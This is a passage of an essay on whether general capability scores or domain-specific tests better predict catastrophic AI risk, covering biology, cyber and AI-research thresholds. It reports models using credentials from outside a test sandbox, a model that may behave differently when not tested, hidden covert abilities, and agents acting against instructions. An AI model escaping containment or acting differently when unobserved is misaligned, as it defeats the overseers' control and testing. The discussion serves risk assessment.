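Chess programs have ratings, which are a good guide to how often one will beat another. Letting a program make its own moves turns it into an agent within the game, but doesn't in itself change its rating. The chatbot and the coding agent both have uneven profiles. Being able to run programs may help the coding agent with arithmetic or let it look up a case, so its profile will change somewhat. But a model that misreads clocks won't necessarily read them better once it can send emails and run programs, and it may then act on its misreadings.

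## Which description an assessment of catastrophic risk needs

A model that misreads clocks might still help someone make a biological weapon. People who assess catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a country's power supply, usually start with a threat model, which describes step by step how someone or something could cause a particular harm. A beginner who wanted to produce a dangerous virus, for instance, would have to plan the work, get the materials, carry out delicate laboratory procedures and notice mistakes. The assessor has to predict how much further the beginner would get with an AI system than with books and a search engine, a difference researchers call uplift.

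If the AI system could cause the harm by itself, the assessor also has to predict what it would do with its abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The later models were more capable, so an assessor could not have predicted this fall from capability alone. But Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than earlier Claude models that it might be in a test, so it could behave worse outside tests.

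An assessor can try to determine whether a system is capable of causing catastrophic harm, or of helping someone else cause it, from a general score or from tests in the relevant domain.

### Predicting hazardous knowledge from a general score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence for using a general score. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on the same scale, they calculated the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. Each model's position on this component was its capabilities score. They then compared these scores with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

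| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemical | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cyber | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues reverse the WMDP scores so that higher means safer, which makes their correlations negative, but the table shows them as positive. For comparison, if a component captures 70.8% of the variance in 12 benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about 0.84. So the hazard tests behaved much like ordinary capability tests. In 2024, models that did better on mathematics and medical questions nearly always did better on questions about dangerous pathogens too.

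"Safetywashing" is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The paper found, for example, that scores on a test of moral knowledge correlated with capability at 0.82, so a company could raise its "ethics" score just by training a larger model. But more capable chat models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A general score can therefore indicate how much dangerous knowledge a model has, but not how easily somebody could extract it.

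The correlations also come from a very wide range of models, the smallest with only half a billion parameters, so they could be much weaker among models of similar capability. And a correlation can help rank models, but it can't show at what score a model becomes dangerous, so somebody still has to test the harmful ability directly in at least a few models.

Developers can also weaken the connection on purpose. In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter post on the model's safety report, thezvi notes that Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5 on many tests but was weaker at cyber attacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. Epoch AI gives the models almost the same general score (161.6 and 162.5). An assessor who looked only at those scores would have treated the two models as equally dangerous.

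### Training computation as a legal threshold

Some laws use an even simpler measure than a capability index. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26.

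Ren and colleagues use a common estimate of training computation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10^25 and fall under the stricter rules, although the extra parameters might make no noticeable difference to what it could do. Lawmakers who choose such a threshold are assuming that scale is a good enough proxy for capability, and that capability is a good enough proxy for danger.

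In Ren and colleagues' data, training computation appeared to be a good proxy for general capability. Among models with only their original training, it had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the capabilities score. Computation is also easy to count before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can't make it look smaller by training the model to do badly on a test.

A training computation threshold becomes a less reliable way to identify dangerous models as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 10^24 operations two years later. A small model trained only on biological data might also be dangerous even if its training used a tiny fraction of the threshold.

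Training computation also leaves out how much computation people use to run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt and would probably do better with more. An attacker can therefore get more out of the same model by paying for longer runs.

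The AI Act accounts for some of these problems. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers can argue that a model above it is an exception. The threshold is best used to decide which models deserve a closer look.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Several AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous domain that require extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two of them to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was somewhat uncertain about CB-2.

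The same model was therefore above one threshold and below another for the same kind of weapon. Nobody could learn this from a general score without first working out which scores correspond to each threshold.

Domain thresholds also help developers decide where to put safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. Anthropic can also adjust one safeguard at a time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% but kept the restrictions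 on virology and toxicology. If Anthropic had only a general score, it would have had to restrict the whole model or none of it.

However, it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2. In one exercise, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on biological problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that it's unclear what higher number would have changed the decision.

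Developers can also change the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold once covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to reach.

Anthropic sets thresholds for specific domains, but it still relies on broad comparisons between models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning holds if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations cover the relevant abilities.

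Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 is looser. Anthropic judged the model very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes, partly because it was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. But a model could be no more capable overall and still be better at hiding what it does, so Anthropic had to consider Opus 5's covert abilities separately.

### When cyber ability ran ahead

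In 2026, a dangerous ability seems to have grown faster than general capability for a while. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. After a year, the horizon would be 5.9 times as long at the new rate, compared with 2.8 times at the old one. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

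Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar jump by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Epoch's general index showed nothing so unusual at the time. A straight line through the record-holding models, rising by 14 points a year, gives an expected score of about 162 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. A government that followed only the general index would have had little warning that cyber ability had jumped. By November the best general score, which Globaia puts at 174, was about 6 points above the same line, although part of that gap could come from Epoch's refitting of the scale.

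This comparison has limits. AISI's test suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so these tests can't show how far ahead it was. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch scales its domain indices to match the general one, so the slopes of the cyber and general indices can't be compared, and only the jump above the cyber trend is informative.

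A defender of the general index can also point out that the general pace of progress was a decent guide to cyber ability until the jump in the spring of 2026. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software tasks.

"Cyber" may itself be too broad a category. Epoch distinguishes finding weaknesses in software from developing exploits, ways of using a known weakness to break in. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at developing exploits, but it's less clear that it was much better at finding weaknesses. Companies with access to it reported far more of them, but they had received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

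This distinction affects what defenders should do. If attackers mainly get better at exploiting known weaknesses, companies need to install security updates faster, because attackers will need less time to turn a published weakness into an attack. If attackers get better at finding unknown weaknesses, companies would have a reason to search their own software before attackers do.

Even a test of complete attacks only approximates a real attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. But AISI had given the model initial access to the network, and nobody was defending the network.

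### From test scores to the laboratory

A model that scores well on biology tests doesn't necessarily give beginners practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

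Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Yet leading models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. An assessor could therefore have tested the right domain and still overestimated how much the models would help in practice, which is a problem for both the single-scale view and the profile view.

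One reason may be that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, mistakes an expert might have spotted. Written advice is also a poor substitute for watching someone do a procedure, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, though. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter of the internet group's or more than doubled it.

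Other results suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval (0.74 to 2.62) included the possibility of no effect.

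The trial also left out some work a real attacker would have to do, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested beginners rather than trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. The models it used are also more than a year old, a long time in this field.

More worryingly, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. The two findings are compatible, because a plan is much easier to produce from written advice than a virus is. A threat model that treats planning and laboratory work as separate steps can account for both.

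### What an intelligence explosion requires

Not all the claims in Good's argument need a general scale. The claim that AI research could speed itself up, for example, requires only that a system be good at AI research.

Suppose each generation of AI makes research *a* times as fast, but the next generation takes *b* times as much work because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Each generation then takes b/a times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.2, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If the times kept shrinking at this rate, an endless series of generations would fit into five years. Something would run out first, such as chips or electricity, but until then progress would keep getting faster. If *b* is 1.8 instead, the next two generations take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows and there is no explosion.

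This version of the argument depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. Both can be measured in ordinary units of work and time, so the argument doesn't require measuring how much more intelligent one system is than another.

Recent evidence is mostly about how much AI already speeds up research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Mythos Preview was announced, estimates that at the start of 2026 AI made engineering work about 1.4 times as fast at AI companies generally and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Research speeds up less than engineering does. If engineers spend half their time writing software and half waiting for experiments, writing the software 1.6 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.23 times as fast.

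METR later gave a higher estimate, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and according to thezvi METR thought the acceleration could be as much as 3 times. But an explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, ten years of progress would take five years, and the next ten years' worth would also take five. One estimate can't show whether the speed-up will grow.

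Anthropic and its critics disagree about how close this is. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below the level of its human researchers and that the model's effect on research was in line with existing trends. When it decided in November that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research either, thezvi objected that METR's estimate made that conclusion hard to defend. The estimate is for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

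A stronger claim is that an explosion in AI research would produce systems that surpass people at everything. This requires the gains in AI research to spread to other fields. They might spread because one underlying ability improves everything, or because larger models get better at hundreds of separate skills at once. Forecasters who expect either can reasonably use a general scale. But the gains could also spread without producing systems that fit a general scale. In Drexler's model, for example, automated researchers build a separate service for each task that people want done.

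Progress would still be slower in fields such as medicine and politics, where success takes longer to check. An explosion in AI research could therefore produce systems that are far better than people at programming but not at politics.

A system like that could still be dangerous. Someone could use it to find and exploit weaknesses in software even if it weren't good at politics. Faster research would also leave less time for safety tests. If a new generation came out every two months, a trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would end just as its models went out of date. Scenarios in which AI systems take control from people require more, including systems that act against their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

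### Dangers that nobody tested for

The best argument for a general index is that assessors can only test for dangers they have thought of. Suppose a new model were extremely good at manipulating financial markets. Tests of biology and hacking wouldn't reveal this, but a large rise in its general score would at least be a reason to look for new dangers. Anthropic's policy uses general capability in this way. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the company must discuss how any "significantly more capable" model affects its previous risk report.

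A general index also remains useful when domain tests become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks, so those tasks can't measure how much better its successors are. An index that keeps adding harder benchmarks can still rank those models, and past experience suggests that the higher-ranked model will usually be better at hacking too.

But an index shows broad improvements much more clearly than narrow ones. If it gave equal weight to 20 skills and a model gained 10 points in just one, its score would rise by half a point. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about 3 points in each direction, so a rise that small would go unnoticed. If the skill was designing pathogens, an assessor who relied on the index would miss the most important fact about the model.

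The best argument for a profile is that it shows which precautions to recommend. An assessor who knows that a model is good at exploits but not at laboratory work can recommend faster security updates and restrictions on hacking, without blocking a student's questions about cell biology. But a profile is only as good as the tests behind it, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that written tests aren't enough.

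Practical trials are slow and expensive, so nobody can run one for every new model. A general index could help to estimate the risk from untested models. If trials had shown that models scoring 150 gave beginners little help and those scoring 180 gave them a lot, a new model at 178 would deserve immediate attention. At present there are hardly any trial results to interpolate between. The strongest model in Hong and colleagues' trial was probably GPT-5, which scores 150 and became available only in the last weeks of the trial. By November 2026 the best model scored 24 points higher.
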